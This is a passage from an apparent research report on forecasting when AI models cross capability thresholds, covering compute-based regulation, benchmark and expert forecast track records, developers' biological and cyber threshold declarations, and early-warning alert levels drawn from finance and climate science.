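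Compute has practical advantages for this purpose. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so it can tell whether a law will apply. Regulators do not have to agree first on a test of dangerousness, and a compute threshold exempts small companies and universities that could never afford such a large training run. Doctors similarly use age to decide whom to screen for bowel cancer, though reaching the screening age does not mean that a patient has the disease.

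The AI Act works like this to some extent. A developer whose model is above the compute threshold can argue that it does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities. Regulators use the threshold to decide which developers have to answer questions, but are supposed to use other evidence to judge what a model can do.

The assumption behind the laws, that larger pretraining runs produce more capable models, was already weakening when the laws came up for debate. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) points to companies' growing use of reasoning at the time a model answers, which uses compute that training thresholds don't cover. A model can become better at a dangerous task without further training if its user pays for it to reason longer.

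Models at a fixed compute threshold also become more capable over time. If methods improve about threefold a year, a model just below the threshold is about as capable as one with three times the compute would have been a year earlier. The threshold can therefore miss increasingly capable models, even as it covers more models because compute budgets have been growing faster than methods have improved.

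McCandlish's disclosure implies that a rule based only on 10²⁶ operations would not apply to most of the Claude models released in 2026. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that McCandlish confirmed the figure includes reinforcement learning. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models did exceed the line. But Nesov also estimates that methods introduced in 2026 made compute about three times as effective, so a model that once needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations might now need only 10²⁶.

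According to IT之家, McCandlish says that relying on this threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, which it expects to affect its own models more than most competitors'. The lower threshold would subject more models to examination, but it wouldn't measure what models can do or how much AI is speeding up research, both of which McCandlish also wants regulators to consider.

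### What a broad index is still good for

Defenders of capability indices can accept most of this and still argue that an index ranks models well. If one factor accounts for about 80% of the differences between models' benchmark scores, then the model with the highest index score is usually among the best at most things. On Epoch AI's index, Claude Fable 5 scores about 162 and GPT-5 scores 150, and their order is not in serious doubt. Models with closer scores are harder to rank. For example, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7 and GPT-5.4 Pro scores 158.6, but their uncertainty intervals overlap.

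The reply is right about ranking, which is useful. An evaluator with time to test only three models should probably pick the three with the highest scores, and a model far below the frontier on every benchmark is unlikely to be the first to do something very difficult. The index also corrects the mistake that comparing GPT-4.5 and o3 by loss alone would produce. Kaplan would like developers to track such a score, though Faisal reports that he would add separate tests of whether models can evade monitoring and how much AI accelerates research.

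Ranking models by general capability is not enough to date a particular capability. Suppose the index explains 80% of the variation in some skill, and models' index scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. A model's skill would then typically match what the index predicts for a model about 5 points higher or lower. If the index rises by 15 points a year, the forecast date is uncertain by about eight months in either direction at the 95% level. That would be respectable for a forecast, but it assumes that someone has already measured how the skill depends on the index and which score corresponds to the threshold.

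Dangerous skills may also follow the index less closely than ordinary ones. Some developers remove hazardous material from the training data, so a model can be strong in general but weak at a critical step of a dangerous task. That weakness can disappear quickly if a later model learns the missing skill from another source, or if a user supplies it.

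## How have forecasts of AI trends and thresholds turned out?

If slow indicators predict trends better than they predict when thresholds will be crossed, past forecasts should show this. A fair test needs forecasts that were recorded in advance, include a number and preferably a range, and have known outcomes. Few AI forecasts meet this standard, and most that do concern 2025 and 2026.

### Benchmark scores at the end of 2025

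*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) predicted how AI agents would score on three benchmarks by January 2026. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems, and Cybench contains challenges from professional cybersecurity competitions. RE-Bench contains open-ended machine-learning problems, and a score of 1 matches a human expert.

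Pimpale and colleagues made their forecasts in two steps. They fitted a straight line through the general capability, z, of record-setting models, and then an S-shaped curve from capability to the benchmark score, y:

z = c × (release date) + d

y = σ(ez + f)

They measured capability by Elo rating, which comes from a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They estimated the constants c, d, e and f from the data.

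Before choosing this method, they tested six versions on 38 existing models by fitting each version to older models and checking its predictions for newer ones. The table gives the typical error for record-setting models, in percentage points.

| Starting point | Directly to the benchmark | Through Elo | Through the main factor in benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
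| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

The best version used the main factor, but Pimpale and colleagues chose Elo because nearly all leading models had an Elo rating. Some of their test periods were only two months long, so the test provides little evidence about errors at 11 months. The test also used question-and-answer benchmarks, which may behave differently from agent benchmarks.

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that asked 421 respondents to forecast the same benchmarks by judgement. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and also covered OSWorld, a set of simple computer-use tasks, and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the outcomes.

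| Benchmark | Score at time of survey | Pimpale, simple agent | Pimpale, best agent | Survey median | Outcome, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | – | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | – | – | 40% | 40.7% |

Pimpale and colleagues' best-agent forecasts were 6 percentage points too high on SWE-bench and 16 points too low on Cybench. Their RE-Bench forecast was too low by 0.40, about a quarter of the range they considered possible, although the final score covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. Their simple-agent forecasts were about 27 points too low on both SWE-bench and Cybench. The actual SWE-bench score, 80.9%, came from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic tested with little more than a command line and a file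 editor, much like the simple agent in the forecast. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that progress might be faster than they predicted because almost all their data came from models without reasoning training.

The survey medians predicted the four percentage scores much better than a forecast of no change would have. Adapting the out-of-sample R² that economists use for stock returns to this comparison gives about 0.91. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the starting scores on SWE-bench and FrontierMath to 71.7% and 24%. Using those starting scores still gives about 0.88. Predictors of stock returns rarely get above a few hundredths, but "no change" is a very easy forecast to beat when every score is rising.

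Epoch AI read the respondents' explanations to see why they had underestimated Cybench scores. Some had judged by how hard the benchmark looked and would have done better by paying closer attention to its past trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

Survey respondents also predicted when machines would outperform people at every task. Those who expected this by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later, so their accuracy in forecasting next year's scores did not show which group had the better long-range date.

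### Dates for reaching a particular score

Pimpale and colleagues also used their curves to forecast dates, by resampling the data 10,000 times and recording when each fitted curve reached a chosen score. The trend and date forecasts use the same data and method, so they can be compared directly. The SWE-bench and Cybench dates below are for the best agents.

| Milestone | Central forecast | 95% range | Outcome |
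|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | March 2026 | October 2025 – September 2027 | April 2026 |
| 90% on Cybench | December 2026 | April 2026 – April 2029 | Probably early 2026 |
| 1 on RE-Bench | December 2026 | August 2025 – May 2033 | By December 2025 |

The SWE-bench forecast was very accurate. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 with a score of 93.9%, a month after the forecast's central date. But the forecast depended heavily on the assumed agent. With the simple agent, the central date for the same score was January 2028.

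It is less certain when a model crossed the Cybench threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could solve nearly every challenge, but the model was allowed 30 attempts at each. If it also passed 90% under stricter conditions, it did so ten months before the forecast's central date and two months before the start of the 95% range.

The date in the RE-Bench forecast was about a year too late. The forecast's range was almost eight years wide because the fitted curve rose slowly. The range contained the outcome but would have been little help to a planner.

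Some forecasters expected benchmarks to rise faster than they did. AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, projected that SWE-bench Verified scores would reach 85% by the end of August. In *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a commenter put the actual score that month at 75%. Another commenter pointed out that the scenario's fastest trend line reached a four-hour time horizon at 80% reliability by the end of 2025. GPT-5 was at 25 minutes in August, so matching that line would have required an almost tenfold rise in under five months, which did not happen.

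A year later, the scenario's forecast of how much AI would speed up research looked too slow. Lifland and colleagues calculated in November 2026 that, if METR's estimates for Anthropic were right, the speedup had reached a level that the scenario did not reach for another five months. The same scenario had been too fast on a coding benchmark that was partly meant to indicate this speedup.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

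Ajeya Cotra published predictions on 14 January 2026. The leading model then had a time horizon of about five hours, and extending the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case the recent pace was faster, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out a few weeks later, with an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. On 5 March Cotra wrote that the January forecast already looked much too conservative, and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

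*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, GPT-6 Astra could do tasks that take people about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the result was at the top of Cotra's January range and 1.7 times the median forecast of 24 hours. At METR's estimated pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the trend would have passed 24 hours by about the end of August, four months before the forecast date.

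The March revision may have raised the forecast too much. At the same pace, the late-November figure of 40 hours would grow to roughly 50 by the end of December, half of Cotra's new guess. Newer models could score higher, and the November figure is not quite the quantity that Cotra forecast, because METR had added longer tasks to its suite. Still, one noisy reading moved the forecast to at least four times its old value.

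Cotra's forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index has been closer. The leading score in January was 154, and the index had been rising by about 15.5 points a year, so Cotra predicted 169. Lee reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The three-point shortfall equals about two months of growth at the earlier rate, and two newer models have since overtaken GPT-6 Astra. But its score is an average across subjects, and it did better in mathematics (170) than in software engineering (164). For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two newer models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

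Cotra also made ten predictions about particular tasks, which are closer to capability thresholds. Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. Cotra scored the predictions in August in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status in August | Harder task (20%) | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
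| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film that resembles a festival entry | Not done |
| Game design | Make a passable visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text game or visual novel | Not done |
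| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a leading journal | Ambiguous |

If the probabilities were right, about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones should be done by the end of the year. The August results fit this fairly well, although Cotra thought milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. Mathematics was well ahead of the forecasts, while logistics and video were roughly on schedule. Cotra notes that these tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

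### When would models match virologists?

The best-documented failure to predict when AI would reach a threshold comes from biology. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) when AI would reach various capabilities.

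Survey participants forecast when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at working out why a laboratory experiment has gone wrong. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's memo on the study, most expected this to happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025, months after the survey.

*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on test questions in their own specialities. o3 scored 43.8% and outscored 94% of the experts on questions from each expert's own field.

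The forecast was therefore wrong by at least five years. Because o3 reached the threshold so soon after the survey, the forecasters probably misjudged what models could already do, and this accounted for much of the error. Testing existing models would have helped a great deal, whereas a better estimate of the rate of improvement would not have fixed the problem. The forecasters also relied on judgement, so their failure is not evidence against extrapolating a measured trend.

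The result mattered because the same experts had linked the test to epidemic risk. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3% for 2028, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the test early in 2026. AI had met that condition well in advance, so by the experts' own reasoning the higher estimate applied.

Written tests measure only part of what a real attack would require, however. In 2025 the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to producing a virus. About 5% of those with access to AI models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that superforecasters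 predicted the results better than specialists in biosecurity or virology did. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028.

AI passed the written threshold years earlier than experts expected, but researchers could not detect the practical help for novices that made the threshold worrying. A forecaster could have been badly wrong about when AI would pass the threshold and still right that practical help would take longer.

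### When developers declared thresholds reached

Anthropic's safety policy links a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, called CBRN-3, to a set of protections called ASL-3, as *AI and biological risk* explains. OpenAI and Google have comparable thresholds. The main announcements about biology and cybersecurity in 2025 and early 2026 were:

| Date | Developer and model | Area | What the developer concluded |
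|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | CBRN weapons | Could not rule out that the model had passed the threshold |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | Treated the model as "High", as a precaution |
| 1 August 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | CBRN weapons | Model had reached an early-warning level |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Cybersecurity | Treated the model as "High", as a precaution |

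None of these developers said it had shown that its model had the dangerous capability. OpenAI, for example, said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In April 2026 Anthropic went further and withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, although it said its safety policy did not require this.

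These are therefore the dates on which developers could no longer be confident that a model was below the threshold. The true crossing may have come later, or earlier if their tests missed some of what the models could do. In February 2025 Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below its threshold. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, probably met OpenAI's similar standard for helping people with basic training. If both judgements are right, a model first gave novices meaningful help at some point in the roughly ten months between those dates. Active Site's trial suggests that this could have happened after December 2025 instead.

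This uncertainty also affects how to score forecasts. The 2025 survey asked for the probability that models would exceed OpenAI's existing risk levels by the end of the year.

| Question | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity rises from low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| CBRN weapons rise from medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy rises from low to medium | 65% | Yes |

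The usual score for such forecasts is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The three scores average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, and events given a 30% chance should still happen 30% of the time. OpenAI also replaced its framework in April 2025, as *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes, so the people scoring the questions had to decide how the old levels applied to new models.

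Epoch AI found that many respondents had doubted that models would help experts invent a new kind of threat, which was probably correct. But models could also meet the threshold by helping people with basic training create a threat, and the respondents underestimated how much models would help them.

Companies have sometimes predicted their own threshold announcements. In July 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate committee that extrapolating from existing systems suggested a substantial risk that AI could supply the missing steps in making biological weapons within two to three years. Anthropic's threshold announcement about Claude Opus 4 came 22 months later. This is impressive for a trend-based forecast, but a forecast of "substantial risk" is hard to prove wrong, and the announcement did not establish that the model could do what Amodei had described.

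Forecasts made closer to the event were more specific. In February 2025, Anthropic saw a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3 protections, and it introduced them three months later. Also in February 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to helping novices with known biological threats, and it announced the "High" level five months later. In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as if each new model could reach "High" in cybersecurity, and it announced that level in February 2026.

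These companies had an advantage over the surveyed experts because they were directly testing the relevant abilities in successive models. However, their forecasts and the outcomes are not fully independent, because each company made both the forecast and the later announcement. A company that expects to reach a threshold soon may be more willing to say that it cannot rule out having reached it.

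Anthropic has also forecast when AI will reach a much broader threshold. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", with abilities at least equal to those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* was sceptical. The deadline has not passed. By August 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but a claim about most fields needs much wider evidence.

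### Forecasts that change before anyone can score them

Many of the best-known forecasts can't be scored yet because they concern events still in the future, but we can see how much they have changed. In 2020 a model by Cotra used comparisons with biological brains and evolution to give a median date of about 2052 for transformative AI. By 2022 Cotra had moved the median to about 2040, partly by changing the weights in the model and the definition of the event.

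Forecasts in large surveys have also shifted. Sarma and colleagues report that between surveys in 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and their date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The two questions describe similar events, but the 2023 answers were still 69 years apart.

A single large revision can be a sensible response to surprising news. Repeated revisions in the same direction are more worrying, because a forecaster who expects to move a date earlier next year should move it now. Sarma and colleagues find the same movement towards earlier dates in surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute, and treat this agreement as useful evidence about direction. But all these forecasters saw the same AI models come out, so their revisions are not independent.

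### Saks's audit of AI forecasts

*The Validation Crisis* (Saks, 2026) applies corrections from quantitative finance to five well-known sets of AI forecasts. Saks, who builds automated trading systems, argues that forecasters try many ways of fitting past data and then report ranges that don't account for this search.

The main tool is the deflated Sharpe ratio, which David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado introduced in 2014. It raises the standard for a Sharpe ratio according to how many strategies someone has tried. Measured in standard deviations of the results across strategies, the expected score of the best of N worthless strategies is approximately

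(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

where γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on a bell curve. The best of 10 worthless strategies should score about 1.6, and the best of 200 about 2.8. A researcher who reports the best of 200 therefore needs a result well above 2.8 before it counts as evidence of skill.

Saks adapted this idea to widen the ranges around AI forecasts. Before calculating, Saks predicted that the range for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 projection would become at least 2.3 times as wide. It became 1.285 times as wide, so a four-year range would grow to about five years rather than more than nine.

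Saks reports this failure and concludes that the method worked but the prediction was overconfident. That may be right, but the result doesn't show that the method works. A test would need to check whether the wider ranges contain the right share of later outcomes. The correction also depends on how many alternatives a forecaster tried, which forecasters rarely publish, and it assumes independent results from an unchanging process. Saks acknowledges these difficulties and marks some results as provisional.

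A correction of this size could sometimes matter. The early end of Pimpale and colleagues' range for Cybench was eight months before their central date. Multiplying that gap by 1.285 would widen it to about ten months and move the early end to February 2026, when Opus 4.6 may have crossed 90%. But correcting for curve-fitting could not have fixed the virology forecasts, because those experts were not choosing among fitted curves. The small factor also does not mean that AI forecasts are reliable, because searching through past data is only one source of error, and a change of pace or a misplaced threshold can cause much larger errors.

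### Did trend forecasts do better?

The errors of the two kinds of forecast are easier to compare in months. If benchmark scores rose evenly through 2025, the survey's median forecast was about five months too late for Cybench, three months too late for OSWorld, less than a month out for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and at most about three months too early for SWE-bench. Cotra's January forecast of the time horizon was about four months too late. The virology forecast was at least five years too late.

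Trend forecasts did much better on these figures, but the comparison is unfair because the benchmark forecasts looked only a year ahead and the virology question had no fixed date. The survey's one-year question about CBRN weapons is a closer match to the benchmark forecasts, and there a 30% forecast followed by a "yes" is only mildly disappointing.

The forecasts for 90% on SWE-bench and expert-level RE-Bench also don't fit a simple contrast between trends and thresholds. Both predicted when a threshold would be reached, and they were off by about one month and one year, respectively. When the threshold is a score on the test being tracked, forecasting the date is mostly the same as forecasting the trend. The worst failure came when forecasters had no measured trend for an ability and misjudged its level at the time.

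The resolved cases are also biased toward forecasts that were too late. If an expert predicts that AI will reach a capability in 2032, the capability may arrive sooner and show that the forecast was too late, but nobody can tell whether the forecast was too early until 2032 has passed. The virology study asked about thirteen capability scenarios. By mid-2025, models had met one and probably a second, both earlier than forecast. Some of the forecasts for the other eleven may turn out to have been too early.

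Even without this bias, there would be too few cases for a firm conclusion. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives five independent 80% ranges, at least four will contain the outcome about 74% of the time. If the forecaster's ranges really contain only half of all outcomes, at least four will still do so about 19% of the time. The AI forecasts are less informative than five independent ones, because most cover the same two years and were affected by the same surprise about how much reasoning models would improve. Sarma and colleagues complain more generally that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration.

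The evidence supports moderate confidence that people can predict scores on established benchmarks a year ahead, usually to within a few months of progress. There is much less reason to trust a forecast of when AI will gain a dangerous ability that nobody has measured directly. For biological and cyber thresholds, it is unclear even whether models have crossed them, so more forecasts will improve the record only if developers also report what their models can help people do.

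## How should early warnings be built on slow indicators?

People who have to act before a dangerous capability arrives can set an alert level, which is an indicator value below the capability threshold. When the indicator reaches that level, they begin closer testing or preparation without waiting for an accurate forecast of the date. Economists and climate scientists have long used warnings of this kind, with mixed results.

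### Warnings of financial crises

In the late 1990s Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart, partly with Saúl Lizondo, developed the signals method for predicting currency and banking crises. Edison, in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, tested and extended it for the US Federal Reserve. The method watches several indicators, and each one gives a signal when it passes a set level. For currency crises, a signal is good if a crisis follows within 24 months and a false alarm if none does. Every month therefore belongs in one of four boxes:

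| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A | B |
| No signal | C | D |

The hit rate is A/(A + C) and the false-alarm rate is B/(B + D). Kaminsky and Reinhart set each indicator's level to minimize the ratio of the false-alarm rate to the hit rate.

In Kaminsky and Reinhart's 1998 study with Lizondo, the best indicator of currency crises was the exchange rate adjusted for inflation. It gave a signal in 25% of the months before crises and in 5% of other months. A crisis followed 67% of its signals, compared with 28% of all months. The first signal came on average 17 months before the crisis. Their method for choosing the level at which an indicator gives a signal favours strict levels, which rarely raise false alarms but also give no signal in most of the months before a crisis. According to *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises*,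 Edison found that the method could identify vulnerable countries but raised many false alarms and could not predict exactly when a crisis would happen.

The best-known indicator of banking crises is the credit-to-GDP gap, which compares the total debt of households and companies, as a share of national income, with that share's long-run trend. Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe reported in 2002 that a gap above 4 percentage points had come before 79% of the crises in their sample, with a false-alarm rate of 18%. But crises are rare. If one begins in 5% of years, the gap gives a correct warning in about 4% of years and a false one in about 17%, so roughly four out of five warnings are false.

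The Basel III international banking rules use the gap as a guide to how much extra capital banks should hold. The suggested amount is zero when the gap is 2 points or less, and rises to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets when the gap reaches 10 points.

The trend is hard to estimate in real time. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The Unreliability of Credit-to-GDP Ratio Gaps in Real Time*, found that later revisions to the US gap were as large as the gap itself. The revisions came mainly from re-estimating the trend at the end of the sample, rather than from corrections to the data. Suppose credit is at 160% of GDP and the trend appears to be 152%. The gap is 8 points, and banks should hold nearly 1.9% more capital. If later data put the trend at 158%, the gap was only 2 points and banks needed no extra capital.

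Defenders of the gap reply that a warning only has to be useful when regulators receive it, even if the estimate changes later. Julia Giese found that the gap gave advance signals of past crises in the UK and that Edge and Meisenzahl's criticism did not seem important there. This is fair, but the UK has had few crises to test it on. Josefine Quast adds that continual revisions can damage a regulator's credibility, because they make the original decision to raise capital requirements hard to justify.

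### Dating a climate tipping point

Climate scientists have tried to go further and estimate a date. The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm surface water north, and it may have a tipping point beyond which it would collapse. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated that it would collapse around the middle of this century if emissions continued on their current course, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095.

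One early-warning method relies on the fact that many systems recover from disturbances more slowly as they approach a tipping point. Their fluctuations grow, and each value depends more strongly on the last, so persistence (ρ) rises towards 1. In the simplest model, if the pressure on the system rises steadily, the square of the recovery rate falls to zero in a straight line. A researcher can therefore fit the line and extend it to the date when it reaches zero.

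That date is very sensitive to error. Suppose the squared recovery rate was 0.8 fifty years ago and is measured at 0.6 now. A straight line through these values reaches zero in 150 years. If today's value is really 0.5, the line reaches zero in 83 years.

Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the method's uncertainties were too large to predict a date. Continuous direct measurements of the circulation began only in 2004, so the Ditlevsens had used sea surface temperatures since 1870 as a substitute. Ben-Yami's team questioned whether these temperatures represent the circulation well, how researchers had filled gaps in the early records, and whether the simple model applies. With different reasonable choices, the estimated date ranged from 2050 to 8065. They did not conclude that the circulation was safe. Signs that a system is losing stability can justify cutting emissions or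 monitoring the system more closely, even when researchers can't use them to predict a date.

### An alert level that needs no date

An alert level for AI can avoid forecasting a date by working backwards from the threshold. Suppose a developer tests its models every τ months and needs s months to put safeguards in place. In the worst case, a model is just below the alert level at one test. The developer notices the crossing τ months later and finishes the safeguards s months after that. The indicator must still be below the threshold at that point, so the alert level has to allow for τ + s months of growth. If the indicator doubles every D months, the rule is

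alert level = threshold × 2^−((τ + s)/D + m)

where m is a margin for error, measured in doublings.

If tests are three months apart, preparation takes six months and the indicator doubles every 3.6 months, the indicator grows by 2.5 doublings (9/3.6) over those nine months. The alert level, before any margin, is therefore a little over a sixth of the threshold. The table applies the rule to METR's 167-hour threshold at three growth rates.

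| Doubling time | Growth in nine months | Alert level as a share of the threshold | Alert level for 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 doublings | 41% | 68 hours |
| 3.6 months | 2.5 doublings | 18% | 30 hours |
| 1.8 months | 5 doublings | 3% | 5 hours |

The rule requires forecasting growth over only the next nine months instead of several years. But someone still has to express the threshold in the indicator's units, and nobody can yet do that reliably for AI help with biological weapons.

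An alert level set for one pace of progress can leave far too little time if the pace increases. Suppose a developer sets it at 30 hours and the pace then doubles. The indicator now takes 4.5 months to go from the alert level to the threshold instead of nine. If the developer notices three months late that the indicator has passed the alert level, it has six weeks left to do six months of work. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a similar change in April 2024, when growth in the best score on its capabilities index rose by 90%. A cautious developer would therefore set the alert level using the fastest pace it considers plausible rather than the latest estimate.

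A jump between two models can use up most of the allowance. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from a chart that Anthropic's internal index stood at about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 161 for Claude Mythos Preview two months later. At the earlier pace of 15.5 points a year, a nine-month allowance is 11.6 points. If Opus 4.6 had been just below an alert level, the jump to Mythos Preview would have used up about 8 of those points, leaving less than three months at the old pace. Testing every major new model before the company uses it widely would catch such a jump sooner than testing on fixed dates, but would not restore the lost time.

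Developers can also shorten the two delays. Testing monthly instead of quarterly would raise the alert level from 18% of the threshold to 26%. If a developer prepared most of the safeguards in advance and needed only two months to finish them, the alert level could be 38% even with quarterly tests. The developer could also pause training while it finished the work, which would stop the capability from growing in its own models but not in its competitors'.

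### How large should the margin be?

The size of the margin depends on what mistakes cost. O'Brien and Wosser, in *An Early Warning System for Systemic Banking Crises*, chose indicators partly by a measure of "usefulness" from Lucia Alessi and Carsten Detken, which takes into account how much policymakers mind false alarms compared with missed crises. If θ is the weight on misses, the loss to a policymaker is

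θ × (miss rate) + (1 − θ) × (false-alarm rate)

Borio and Lowe's credit gap missed 21% of crises and had a false-alarm rate of 18%. If misses and false alarms are weighted equally, the loss is 0.195, much lower than the 0.5 from ignoring the indicator. With a weight of 0.8 on misses, the loss is 0.204, slightly higher than the 0.2 from treating every year as dangerous, so a policymaker who cares that much more about misses would do better to stay prepared all the time than to rely on the indicator.

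A similar calculation can set the margin for an AI alert. Suppose being ready a month too early costs a, and being ready a month too late costs b. Moving the alert a month earlier wastes a if the developer would have been ready in time anyway, and saves b if it would have been late. The two balance when

chance of being late = a/(a + b)

The table applies this formula to the 167-hour threshold with a 3.6-month doubling time. It assumes the error in the time horizon follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one doubling, roughly what METR's interval for Opus 4.6 implies.

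| Cost of a month late, relative to a month early | Acceptable chance of being late | Margin | Alert level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | None | 30 hours |
| 5 times | 17% | 1.0 doublings | 15 hours |
| 20 times | 5% | 1.7 doublings | 9 hours |
| 100 times | 1% | 2.3 doublings | 6 hours |

The chances apply to the worst case, in which the model narrowly missed the alert level at the previous test. They leave out errors in the estimates of the pace and the threshold's location, so a real margin should be larger.

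Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, had passed the two lowest of these levels in February 2026. At METR's estimated pace, the trend passed the highest one by about the end of June. A developer using this rule would have been on alert for most of the year, which is tolerable only if the response is easy to sustain. Running more tests does little harm compared with missing a dangerous model, so the level that triggers them can be low. Withholding a product or pausing training is much more disruptive, so a developer needs stronger evidence before doing either.

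### Safety buffers in company policies

Some AI companies have used similar rules. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute," which combines training compute with improvements in methods. The policy aimed for test results to raise an alarm while models were still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous capability. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of later training.

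If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and better methods make it three times as effective each year, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, and a sixfold buffer lasts only about eight months. A fourfold increase, the longest gap allowed between compute-based tests, takes more than six of those months, which leaves less than two to respond. Anthropic's policy dealt with this partly by requiring a pause if safeguards were not ready.

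Google has also reported an alert working as intended. In 2025 it found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks but not the capability threshold. Google thought a later version might reach the threshold within months, and sped up its work on safeguards.

METR catalogued 12 company policies and found that 9 included capability thresholds, 9 specified how often the company would test, and 8 specified when it would stop developing a model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports these counts and proposes minimum thresholds for all companies and a shared way to measure them. A company could still set stricter thresholds.

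A comparison of cyber thresholds shows why alerts at different companies don't mean the same thing. OpenAI's "High" level depends on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google's depends on how much additional harm a model is expected to cause, so the same model could reach OpenAI's level without reaching Google's. Anthropic put off setting a cyber threshold and then dropped the category from its policy in February 2026, two months before it withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking capabilities.

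To make such thresholds comparable, Anterola and colleagues convert them into expected yearly harm:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

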